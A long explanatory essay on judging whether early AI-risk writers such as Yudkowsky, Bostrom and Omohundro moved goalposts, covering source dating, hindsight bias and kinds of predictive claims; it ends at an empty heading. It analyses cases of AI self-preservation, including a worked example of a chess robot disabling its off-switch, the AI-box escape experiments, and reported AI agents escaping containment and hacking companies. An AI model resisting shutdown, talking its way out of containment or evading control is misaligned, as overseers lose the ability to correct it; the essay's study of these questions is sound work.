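# What early AI risk writers predicted: judging later restatements and charges of goalpost-moving

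## What a goalpost-moving charge claims, and the early texts in dispute

From the late 1990s, a small group of writers argued that people might soon build machines more intelligent than themselves, and within a few years some of them were warning that such machines could be disastrous. The two best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Critics who compare these early texts with the AI systems now in daily use say that some of the claims failed, and that the writers or their defenders have quietly changed what the claims were. This is a charge of moving the goalposts, which means changing what would count against a claim after the evidence has come in. The usual answer is that the critics misread the texts from the start.

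One such dispute concerns a 2007 essay in which Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes. Someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it throws her out. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, summarized the dispute in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), calling his summary a rough caricature. In his summary, critics observe that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, mostly does what people mean, and they conclude that Yudkowsky and his colleagues should now think the problem is easier than they used to say. The people at MIRI reply that they always thought the difficulty lay in getting an AI to care about human values, not in getting it to understand them.

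### The parts of the charge

A charge of goalpost-moving involves an early text, here the 2007 essay, a later event, here the good behaviour of GPT-4, and a restatement, here MIRI's reply. A restatement is a later account, by the author or a defender, of what the early text claimed. The charge is that the restatement is weaker than the original. Restating a claim is not enough for an accusation, since authors explain their old work all the time.

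A restated claim can be called weaker than the original if some event that would have shown the original to be false would not show the restatement to be false. The change looks worst when that event has happened. Barnett's version of the charge fits this pattern. On his reading, people at MIRI once thought it hard both to specify a function that evaluates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does and to get an AI to care about maximising it. If they now mention only the second task, progress on the first no longer counts against them. MIRI's defenders dispute that reading of the old texts.

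A defender can contest any part of the charge. The critic may have misread the text, or the event may be irrelevant to it because the author was writing about machines far more capable than GPT-4. Sometimes the restatement comes from someone other than the original author. For example, Barnett treats Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI as a group, though he grants that each has his own views.

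A defender may also give up the old prediction and deny that the argument depended on it. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. Collier thinks it has spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump in ability from below human level to far above it. Collier disagreed, so their dispute is over whether fast takeoff was a load-bearing premise, one without which the conclusion no longer follows.

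### Clarification, revision and retreat

Restatements differ in whether the claim has changed and whether the author admits it. A clarification commits the author only to what the earlier text already did. In a revision, the author openly changes the claim. In a retreat, the author changes the claim, usually to a weaker or narrower one, but presents it as what he or she meant all along.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which covers a fairly uncontroversial subject, shows the difference. It proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and redesigns itself until it is more intelligent. Yudkowsky thought a private effort would probably be too slow and that the job would take a whole industry working from an open-source design. After he and others set up the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a notice at the top of the document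 saying that much of it was now obsolete. The industry might be unnecessary, he wrote, and a private research team would design the seed AI, because he now understood better how to build one. This is a revision, since the document contains the old claim, the new claim and the reason for the change.

The plan also set a target date of 2010, with 2005 preferable. A reader might remember this as a forecast that superhuman AI would arrive by 2010. Yudkowsky could object by pointing to the passage where he called 2010 "not the most likely date" and explained it as a deadline for getting ahead of destructive nanotechnology. That would be a clarification, since both points were in the original.

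If he had left off the notice and written in 2001 that he had always had a small private team in mind, that would have been a retreat. His claim would have changed exactly as much as it actually did. The only difference is that he would have told readers it had not changed.

Readers need to know whether an author has retreated from a claim because they may have to change their own minds. Someone who found an argument convincing partly because of a claim that later failed should now find it less convincing, and should perhaps trust the author's other forecasts a little less. A retreat hides the reason to do either. This matters in practice for AI risk because much of what these authors warn of has not happened, so readers must rely on their judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier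 argues that such proposals follow from quite specific beliefs about how dangerous AI will arise, and that a change in those beliefs should therefore change the policy.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake of taking a clarification for a retreat, and so think less of an author who was right, or at least consistent. Even when an author has retreated, the new claim may be true and well supported. Barnett himself thinks that MIRI's arguments today matter far more than any mistakes it made ten years earlier, though he still wants people to acknowledge when the evidence has changed.

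### Some technical ideas

Much of the early writing assumes an agent with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's probability given that action by the outcome's number, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest total. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* that maximises Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

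U gives no weight to anything its designer leaves out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. In an invented numerical example, a full cauldron scores 1 and anything else scores 0. After some pouring, the cauldron is 99 per cent likely to be full, and one more bucket would raise that to 99.5 per cent. The broom fetches the bucket because doing so raises expected utility from 0.99 to 0.995, and the wet floor subtracts nothing. MIRI's writers used the term "value identification problem" for the task of specifying a function that distinguishes the outcomes people value from those they do not.

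A programmer can try to write such a function, or any other part of an AI, by hand, and in principle somebody can then read the rules in the code. To make a trained system, programmers instead write a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs score well on examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and they are hard to work out from the numbers. MIRI's researchers drew this contrast in a technical agenda that Barnett quotes. They wrote that a rule for recognising cats in pictures is implausibly difficult to program directly, but that a system can learn to recognise cats from data, and they hoped that an AI could learn human values in a similar way.

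A language model, such as GPT-4, is a trained system of this sort. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a large body of human writing, then train it further, often with people's ratings of its answers, to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Outer alignment means giving an AI system the right objective, and inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective. The broom is a failure of outer alignment, because it did what its objective rewarded and the objective was bad. Inner alignment could fail in a program trained to reach the exit of a maze if every exit in the training mazes happened to be green. The program may learn to head for green things instead. It would then get a perfect score in training but go wrong in the first maze with a green wall, even though its designers had rewarded the right thing.

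The terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" have become important in arguments over old texts. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many readers took the story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips as a lesson about outer alignment, but Yudkowsky has since said he intended one about inner alignment. Both terms date from 2019, later than every text listed below, so anyone who says that an essay from 2003 or 2007 was "about" one or the other is restating it in later terms.

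### The early texts, by date

People are still arguing over the oldest of these. In September 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker turned down a public debate with the blogger Scott Alexander. He explained why in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), where he repeated that most scenarios of AI doom are "preposterous" and listed the paperclip maximiser first.

- 1996–2001: Yudkowsky's early writings. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced an essay whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to reach the Singularity, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, as fast as possible. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, offered "educated guesses" about life afterwards, and *The Plan to Singularity* followed a year later. By June 2001, Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had turned to the design of a benevolent AI's goals.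 An Alignment Forum summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, lists an "ultrarapid takeoff" as the scenario he then thought most likely.

- 2003: Bostrom's ethics paper. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a superintelligence that turns the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories because well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing its goals. He also wrote that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and that people could ask a superintelligence to work out what they really meant by a request. The text on his website is a slightly revised version of the printed one.

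- 2006: Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which he drafted that year for a book that came out in 2008. He warned readers against assuming that an AI would have humanlike motives, and argued that the village idiot and Einstein sit close together on the scale of possible minds.

- 2007: "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky's essay with the burning building. He argued that even a simple wish rests on a great many unstated values, which no short formula captures.

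- 2008: the debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson over whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. They argued it out on a blog, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

- 2008: "The Basic AI Drives", by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to protect themselves, gather resources and preserve their goals unless their designers take steps against it.

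- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which put the case at book length and took it to a much wider readership. Among much else, Bostrom argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal.

- 2016 and 2017: two talks by MIRI researchers. Yudkowsky, asking why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, told a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function. Soares told the story of the broom and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

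### How the technology turned out

In 1999 Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to need "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding and architectural design". He did not think a few simple principles would be enough, even with a lot of hardware or knowledge. The best existing example he could find was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had done original work in game-playing and chip design. In 2003 Bostrom recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit, "declarative" goal-structure and one clearly identified top goal, arguing that such a machine would have no reason to give up a friendly goal. According to Collier, the AIs in Yudkowsky's blog posts of the following years were also hand-coded, each with its own architecture. Like most AI researchers at the time, Yudkowsky doubted for years that neural networks would achieve much, and he has since said that he was mistaken.

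The method that produced the actual systems looks much more like the one he had set aside. Developers apply a fairly simple training procedure to vast amounts of human text, using vast amounts of hardware, and nobody types in a top goal. Users tell the system what they want in ordinary English, and by the time Collier wrote, 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT.

AI also gained abilities in an unexpected order. In 2010 Yudkowsky answered "Well said" to a commenter who thought that controlling the fate of the Earth was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. AI became fluent in English well before it could do anything like control the fate of the Earth. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match people in general science. Barnett quotes both remarks and suspects that MIRI's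 people thought it so hard to specify an AI's objectives because they expected language skills to come too late to help.

How much this matters varies from claim to claim. Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence left open what it would be made of, and allowed for cultured brain tissue. Collier expects Yudkowsky and Soares to say that the essential dynamics of superintelligence do not depend on any particular architecture, but then wonders why their book spends so long on how developers train current systems.

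AI also changed after GPT-4, so a critic who wrote in 2023 and a defender who wrote in late 2026 were comparing the old texts with quite different systems. Bostrom had pictured a superintelligence as an autonomous agent that could take the initiative and make its own plans, and the chatbots of 2023 were not much like that. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that were automating hours-long programming tasks in 2025, and others that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July.

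## Finding out what was written

Showing that a restatement is weaker than the original requires having the original. But people often argue about early AI writing from summaries and memories, and at least one long argument of this kind collapsed when somebody looked up the old comments. The first step is to find the text and establish its date, version and audience.

The relevant date is when the author wrote the text, which may not be when it was published. Yudkowsky, for instance, wrote his chapter on AI and global risk two years before the book containing it came out. The version also matters because web pages change. Yudkowsky has added a note to "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", and the wiki entry on the paperclip maximizer has been renamed.

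The audience is the easiest of these to lose track of. Critics quote Yudkowsky's remark "I'm no fan of neurons" as a verdict on neural networks, the family of programs that includes today's language models. He made it in a blog comment, replying to someone who signed as Marvin Minsky and was defending *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of early neural networks. The blog did not thread its comments then, so the remark now seems to address nobody in particular. But he added that his view might be clearer from other posts, so he was not speaking only about that book.

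### Ranking the evidence

Where the evidence conflicts, some kinds deserve more trust than others. From strongest to weakest:

1. A dated text that the author can no longer alter, such as a printed book or a message that a mailing list sent to its subscribers.
2. An archived copy of a web page. The Internet Archive holds a copy of the Singularity Institute's introductory page from 17 October 2000. That proves the words were online by then, though not who wrote them or how much earlier.
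3. The page as it stands today, after any edits. Its value depends on whether the author marked the changes. *The Plan to Singularity*, with its notice above the old claims, is nearly as good as an archived copy. An unmarked edit can mislead everyone who comes later.
4. Quotation or paraphrase by other people. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that programs playing the board game Go might beat the human champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, two years after the book came out. Anyone who retells the passage without the "if" has turned an extrapolation into a forecast.
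5. Memory, including the author's own.

This ranking of sources is only a default. A long quotation with a link to its source is better evidence than a page that someone has rewritten without saying so. An author's memory also deserves more weight when it counts against the author, since people have little reason to invent past mistakes of their own.

### Hindsight bias

Memory comes last because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff measured it in three experiments published in 1975 as "Hindsight ≠ Foresight". In the first, he gave people a short account of an unfamiliar episode, such as the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups were each told that a different ending had occurred.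 Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the account.

People who were told no outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57 per cent. The British did win, but whether the report was true made little difference. People who had read that the Gurkhas won put the probability of a Gurkha victory at 38 per cent, against 21 per cent among those who were told no outcome.

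In the other two experiments, Fischhoff asked people who knew an ending to answer as if they did not know it, or as other people without that knowledge would. They still gave the reported ending too high a probability. They had largely failed to notice how the knowledge had affected their judgement, so they could not correct for it.

A study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, also from 1975, comes closer to the situation of an author looking back. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of various results, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they were asked to recall their estimates. They tended to remember their estimates as higher than they had been for results they believed had happened, and lower for results they believed had not.

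Going back to the text removes some of this, but probably not all. In the first experiment, the ending people had read also changed which details of the account they thought were relevant. Similarly, two readers may both quote an old essay accurately but notice different passages. One who knows that neural networks succeeded will notice every joke mocking them, while one who worries about systems that nobody understands will notice the warnings about opacity.

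Informal tallies of hits and misses have a related weakness, which is that a community may remember its flashy successes and forget its failures. A commenter made this point on *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people follow AI risk. The post's author, dropping the satire, compared this to amateur stock-pickers, who often believe they are beating the market without comparing their returns with it. Loose predictions about AI are harder to measure than stock returns.

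### What Yudkowsky thought of neural networks

People agree that Yudkowsky once doubted neural networks, but disagree about how strongly he doubted them, why, and which method he preferred.

Training a neural network adjusts the numbers that set the strengths of the connections between many simple units. "Connectionist" is an older word for this approach, and "deep learning" means using networks with many layers. Symbolic AI manipulates explicit symbols according to rules, which people usually write by hand. Its classic form is called GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI".

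In November 2008 Yudkowsky published a blog post called "Logical or Connectionist AI?", in which he objected to dividing the whole field into logical and connectionist camps. He rejected old-fashioned symbolic AI, writing that "the type of systems usually termed GOFAI will not yield general intelligence", even on a computer the size of the moon. He wrote that neural networks had also been "failing" for thirty years, by which he meant "not yet succeeding", but said he drew no particular conclusion from this. He complained that people still presented neural networks as a daring new idea.

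Yudkowsky also described a robot that ran on a neural network of about twenty neurons. Its builders had copied the network from biology in detail and given each neuron its own name and equation, and they knew how the whole thing worked. He asked where such a machine was supposed to fit in the division between the camps.

In late 2025 Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of MIRI, gave a very different account on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bouchard wrote that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky had thought symbolic AI more likely than deep learning to lead to general intelligence, and that he had later changed his view without explaining why. A commenter replied that this seemed made up, and linked to the 2008 post. Bouchard insisted that Yudkowsky had said in a Facebook group that deep learning was not the "royal road" to general intelligence, but admitted not knowing what sort of system he had in mind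 instead. A commenter then asked Bouchard to find the Facebook post, and agreed that it should count against Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster if it existed.

Bouchard had told this story in several threads, and the details varied. In one version, the exchange took place around 2015 to 2017 and Yudkowsky was "leaning toward" symbolic AI. In another, it took place around 2017 and he thought symbolic AI would succeed where deep learning would not. Bouchard also claimed to remember the conversation vividly.

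On 18 January 2026 Bouchard added a correction to these comments. After finding the old Facebook exchanges, which involved Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger and dated from around 2016 to 2018, Bouchard reported having misremembered important details and asked readers to treat the recollections as unreliable. The correction does not specify those details, but it links to a separate comment in which Bouchard described the exchanges, and that comment is the one to consult and cite. By itself, the correction withdraws a piece of evidence but does not establish that Yudkowsky held the opposite view.

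The 2008 post could not have settled the matter either. Yudkowsky might have changed his mind in the eight years that followed, and, as another commenter noted, people use "good old-fashioned AI" for anything from logical deduction on symbols to everything that is not deep learning. Yudkowsky had also praised Eurisko, a symbolic program, in 1999. But Bouchard was the one making the claim, and a vivid account was no substitute for the post itself. The correction was proper because it appeared beside the old statements, where anyone who had read them could find it.

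### Testing the readings against the wording

One reading of the 2008 post is that Yudkowsky doubted neural networks would ever work. He wrote nothing to suggest that he expected them to triumph. In other essays from 2007 and 2008, he compared a standard artificial network's resemblance to biology with a voodoo doll's resemblance to its victim, and mocked people who built something brain-like and waited for intelligence to emerge. One critic usefully suggested comparing how likely someone would be to write such passages if he expected neural networks to succeed and if he did not. The passages are much easier to explain if he did not expect success.

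Low expectations are weaker than a prediction of failure, though. In the same post, he flatly predicted that old-fashioned symbolic AI would fail even on a computer the size of the moon. He made no such prediction in the passage on neural networks, where he drew no conclusion from thirty years of failure and added that not every old idea is bad.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, explains it differently, saying that Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work and mainly objected that they were inscrutable and would be extremely hard to make safe. The 2008 post supports this only indirectly. Yudkowsky liked the robot partly because its builders understood it, but his mockery of neural networks was about hype, not safety.

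The chapter he drafted in 2006 is much better support. In it he called neural networks opaque and said that they could not easily be made otherwise. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which researchers had mature, powerful techniques that could produce an unfriendly AI, but would have to redo decades of work to produce a friendly one. So he had written down the safety objection well before neural networks took off, and Gwern did not invent it afterwards to defend him. The objection is also compatible with low expectations of neural networks, since a person can think that a method probably won't work and would be dangerous if it did.

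Gwern concedes that Yudkowsky, and nearly everyone else on the same forum, got the timing wrong. Gwern recalls that in 2008 even enthusiasts had little better to show than winning contests at reading handwritten digits. This account is a fair corrective to hindsight, though it relies on memory. Another critic thought the safety defence did little good, because preferring a safer approach doesn't help much if no other approach ever had a chance.

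Yudkowsky's 2008 wording best fits the reading that he was mocking the marketing of neural networks. He attributed their reputation to a successful marketing campaign thirty years earlier, and he was addressing people who kept offering them as the new revolution. That reading doesn't explain everything he wrote in those years, because he used the voodoo-doll comparison to attack an argument for expecting neural networks to work. The robot doesn't show that he secretly favored the approach either, because its twenty neurons with individual equations have very little in common with a language model.

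One defender suggested that if Yudkowsky had foreseen what neural networks could do, he would have kept it out of his public writing for fear of encouraging a dangerous technology. The critic who proposed the test above replied that a forecaster can keep a prediction secret and still prove its date by publishing a hash, a short string of characters computed from the hidden text. Anyone who later sees the text can repeat the computation and confirm that the text existed when the hash was published. Without such evidence, a secret correct prediction deserves no credit. Yudkowsky does not appear to claim that he made one. When the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him in 2021 whether, between about 2008 and 2015, he had predicted anything AI would be able to do before reaching general intelligence, he said that none especially came to mind.

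In a 2023 interview on Lex Fridman's podcast, he agreed that his intuition had been wrong, which supports the reading that he expected little. This admission deserves more weight than most recollections because it goes against both his interest and the usual hindsight bias. It still needs to be quoted carefully. Gwern asked which neural networks he was supposed to have written off, and took him to have been sceptical of deep learning in particular rather than of every kind of network.

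Duncan Sabien of MIRI remembers that Yudkowsky was fairly agnostic about methods all along, though he presents this only as his own understanding. His recollection fits Yudkowsky's refusal to join either camp in 2008, but not the sentence about the moon-sized computer.

A critic can therefore write that in 2007 and 2008 Yudkowsky expected little from neural networks and was wrong, but the texts don't support the stronger claim that he predicted they could never work. The 2008 post contradicts the claim that he favoured old-fashioned symbolic AI at the time. Evidence of his views around 2016 has to come from the recovered comments. A defender can say that he warned early about opacity, but that warning doesn't prove he had no doubts about whether the method would work.

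### Texts the author has disowned

Yudkowsky has disowned much of his earliest writing, but critics still quote it. Their favorite forecast is about nanotechnology, or molecular-scale machinery, and it appears on Ben Garfinkel's 2022 list of Yudkowsky's failed predictions. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* reproduces the passage, which Yudkowsky wrote to a mailing list in early 1999, when he was 19. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it". His most realistic estimates were that "nanowar" would come before 2015 and that a seed AI would surpass human intelligence in 2020. The earliest date he gave for nanowar was 2003.

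The satirical post summarises this as a forecast of a 70 per cent or greater chance of human extinction from nanotechnology. Yudkowsky did not assign the whole 70 per cent to nanowar, though the inference is natural because it is the only danger named in the passage. The post's title and opening are also about "grey goo", nanobots that copy themselves until they have killed everyone, whereas Yudkowsky wrote about a war. The post includes the full quotation and an archive address, so readers can check this quickly.

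The same post quotes the Singularity Institute's page of October 2000. The institute's best guess was that its AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", though it said this depended heavily on funding. The institute also denied, as Yudkowsky had in his plan the year before, that general intelligence would appear "if we simply add enough data or computing power". The page is useful evidence of what the institute expected at the time, whether or not Yudkowsky still agrees with it.

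After an author disavows a claim, nobody should present it as their current view, but it remains part of their forecasting record. Someone estimating how far to trust Yudkowsky's predictions may reasonably give less weight to what he wrote at 19 than to what he wrote at 29, but should still give the earlier writing some weight, especially if he reached both conclusions by similar reasoning.

The scope and date of a disavowal matter too. Yudkowsky's notice of July 2000 applied to *The Plan to Singularity*, so it does not cover a page his institute had online in October. The date counts in his favour, because he withdrew parts of the plan years before its 2010 target. If he had waited until 2011, readers would have had more reason to suspect that he withdrew them because the plan had failed.

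Authors who disown a text, and their defenders, also shouldn't cite it when it makes them look good. In 1999 a teenager picked 2020 for transformative AI, which might impress a sympathetic reader in the 2020s. That date comes from the same message as the nanowar, so anyone who sets aside the nanowar because the writer was young should set aside the date too.

An author who disowns a text does not withdraw the same argument made by someone else. Yudkowsky cannot retract Bostrom's 2002 argument, which the satirical post also quotes, that it would be desirable to get superintelligence early because it would reduce other dangers, including those from nanotechnology. If an author repeats a disowned claim later, the critic should cite the later text. Yudkowsky treated an ultrarapid takeoff as the most likely scenario in 2001, but he argued for a fast takeoff again, at length, in his 2008 debate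 with Hanson, so the debate is the better source to cite.

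## Deciding what kind of claim a passage makes

A critic who has the right text still has to show that it contains a prediction. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh count a statement about future AI as a prediction if it could turn out to be false, so that people who believe it should expect to see different things than people who don't (*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, 2014). An author gets no credit for a statement that fits every possible future, because it could not have turned out to be false.

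Most of the disputed passages are forecasts with dates, conditional claims, claims that something is possible, illustrations, or "even if" arguments that grant an opponent the best case. Each kind can be wrong in a different way, and people who disagree about whether a prediction failed often disagree about which kind of claim it was.

### Dated forecasts

In 1999 Yudkowsky argued that transformative nanotechnology would probably appear suddenly and "no later than 2010". No such technology had appeared by the end of 2010, so the forecast failed. Ben Garfinkel put it first among the clear-cut examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

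Hedges make other cases harder to judge. In October 2000 the Singularity Institute guessed when its AI would surpass human intelligence. The guess looked poor by 2011, but the whole range wasn't ruled out until the end of 2020. The institute's remark about funding also makes the forecast partly conditional. A defender could say that the money never came, but would then have to show how much the institute had been counting on and how far short its funding fell.

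### Conditional claims

A conditional claim has the form "if someone builds X, then Y will follow". It needs no date, and it fails only if someone builds X and Y does not follow.

Omohundro (2007) made a claim of this kind in *The Basic AI Drives* when he argued that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" would try to improve themselves, protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". So the claim applies only if the system is advanced enough and nobody has taken steps against the drive.

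In a March 2008 talk, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. Unless its builders are very careful, he said, it will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. It will resist being turned off because it can't win games while it is off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it expects to win 1,000 games if it keeps running, and that there is a 10 per cent chance somebody will switch it off before it plays any. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 wins. If disabling the switch takes the time of five games, it can expect 995 wins by doing so, so it disables the switch. Builders could counteract this drive by subtracting the equivalent of 200 wins for tampering. Disabling the switch would then be worth only 795 wins, so the robot would leave it alone.

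An ordinary chess program that lets its user close the window is not a counterexample, because it doesn't represent the fact that it can be closed and so doesn't meet the first condition. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on the blog of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, missed this when it took Omohundro's paper to be about AIs "of the kind we already have". The misreading is partly understandable, because Omohundro told his 2008 audience that his argument covered every system discussed at their conference. But he meant what those systems would become after learning and self-improvement had made them powerful.

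The second condition is harder to apply. Suppose a very capable AI agent lets its operators shut it down. A defender of Omohundro can reply that its developers trained it to do so, and that this training was explicit counteraction. That may be true, but if any training that leads to good behaviour counts as counteraction, no well-behaved system could be evidence against the claim. The defender should say beforehand which kinds of training count.

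Omohundro went further about self-improvement. He thought it hopeless to try to stop powerful systems from improving themselves, since a truly intelligent machine would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If simple barriers did hold such machines, that would count against him. He also listed a few odd exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to have a different goal, so building one of those would not test his claims.

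Omohundro (2016) restated the drives years later in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, writing that if your goal is to play good chess, and having more resources helps, then you should try to get more resources. This is hard to deny, and no machine's behaviour could refute it, because it is about what a chess player has reason to do. The original paper was about what machines will do, so it is the version to use when scoring Omohundro's prediction.

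### Claims that something is possible

Armstrong and his co-authors split Omohundro's thesis into two claims. The weaker claim is that an AI of no special design *could* end up with these drives, which they think is almost certainly true. The stronger claim is that it very likely *would*, which they think needs extra assumptions that the paper doesn't defend. For one thing, people are intelligent and have goals, yet many turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational. Omohundro also relied on a theorem that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, but an agent that loses only small amounts this way in practice has little reason to remake itself.

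They conclude that Omohundro's work is better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. That seems fair as a judgment of the argument, but he did write that it "will" happen.

A single example proves a claim that something is possible. Refuting such a claim is much harder, because if something hasn't happened yet, that is little evidence that it can't, unless people have tried hard to make it happen. The critic usually needs a reason why it can't happen.

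Yudkowsky made a possibility claim in 2002 when he wrote that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than people do, could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. He had tested this twice that year by playing the AI in a private chat. The other player, the gatekeeper, was supposed to refuse to let him out for at least two hours, but both gatekeepers let him out. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They still make his claim more plausible, because the kind of AI he described should be more persuasive than he is. If he had lost, that would have been only weak evidence against the claim, because such an AI might succeed where he failed.

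### Illustrations and parables

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* begins "Imagine a world much like this one", then describes a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars one night begin to change in brightness. This scenario is a hypothetical rather than a prediction, so a critic can dispute only the story's moral, which is roughly that minds much quicker than their keepers could work out a great deal from very little evidence. The burning building in Yudkowsky's essay on wishes is also a hypothetical, and a critic can dispute only the point it illustrates.

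A story may contain a prediction. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil talks with Molly, an imaginary person who lives through the coming century. Armstrong and his co-authors say that such a story is neither a prediction nor evidence, but that its characters' reactions imply something about how real people would react. They extract from Molly's story the prediction that people will perceive feelings in AIs, even ones quite unlike humans. They admit that an author may disown a prediction extracted this way, so a critic should state it separately and give some reason to think the author believed it.

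### The AI box as an "even if" argument

In an "even if" argument, the author accepts an assumption that favours an opponent and argues that the opponent's conclusion still doesn't follow. The long dispute over keeping AI in a box began with an argument of this kind.

Early critics often said that a dangerous AI needn't be a problem because its builders could isolate it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, presented this argument and a reply to it as a dialogue. The first speaker proposes sealed hardware that can communicate only with the original programmers, who will keep the AI inside until they are convinced it is safe. The second replies that this might work for "dumber-than-human AI", but that a transhuman AI would convince them to let it out.

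AI companies trained their systems on text from the internet, connected them to it, and let them run code and talk to the public instead of isolating them. Some people have concluded that the early writers were wrong, because they had argued at length about an AI escaping from a box and no company built one. Duncan Sabien of MIRI replied that these people are confused. By his account, the other side said that any competent lab would keep its AI cut off, with only a few trusted employees in contact with it, and MIRI answered that a sufficiently sophisticated system would get out even then. He thinks people often mistake MIRI's attempts to show how hard the problem is for concrete predictions.

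Saying that a safeguard would fail does not predict that anyone will build it. Someone who says a levee won't stop the next flood, for example, is not proved wrong if the town never builds the levee. Yudkowsky argued that a box would fail to contain a transhuman AI, and he could be right about that even if nobody ever builds the box. The people whose argument did depend on someone building it were those who cited it as their reason not to worry.

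The 2002 texts also support Sabien. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky's opponent proposes isolation. Yudkowsky also said he would run the test only with people who actually advocated a box for transhuman AI and couldn't imagine how such an AI would persuade them.

A transhuman AI that stayed in its box while people talked to it would count against Yudkowsky's argument. Successfully isolating a weaker system would not, because he had allowed for that. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that OpenAI's models had got out of a test environment that the company called highly isolated, though one security expert said it had never been truly sealed. This is evidence that isolation is difficult in practice, but it doesn't show that an AI can talk its way past a determined gatekeeper, which was Yudkowsky's claim in 2002.

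Critics sometimes add that thousands of people have connected AI programs to the internet without disaster. This is a better objection, but it applies to a different claim, that AI is dangerous when nobody isolates it. Its strength depends on how capable the connected programs were.

Yudkowsky and Soares later gave their own account of the debate in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book. Their first answer is "They won't." That is a forecast about developers, but the labs had already connected their systems by the time the page was published. The 2002 argument was not a forecast of whether developers would isolate AI, so crediting Yudkowsky with foreseeing what the labs did would require an earlier text in which he predicted it.

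On the same page, they also restate the old argument. They say their point about fifteen years ago was that an AI which can't affect the world is safe but useless, and that any channel which makes it useful also makes it dangerous. They say people often misunderstand this as a claim that a clever AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. They may well have made the argument about usefulness around 2010, and a text from those years could confirm it. But in 2002 the whole argument was that an AI could manipulate its gatekeeper, which Yudkowsky called the "very strong claim under dispute", so a reader who remembers it that way has not misunderstood him.

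### Relabelling a failed forecast

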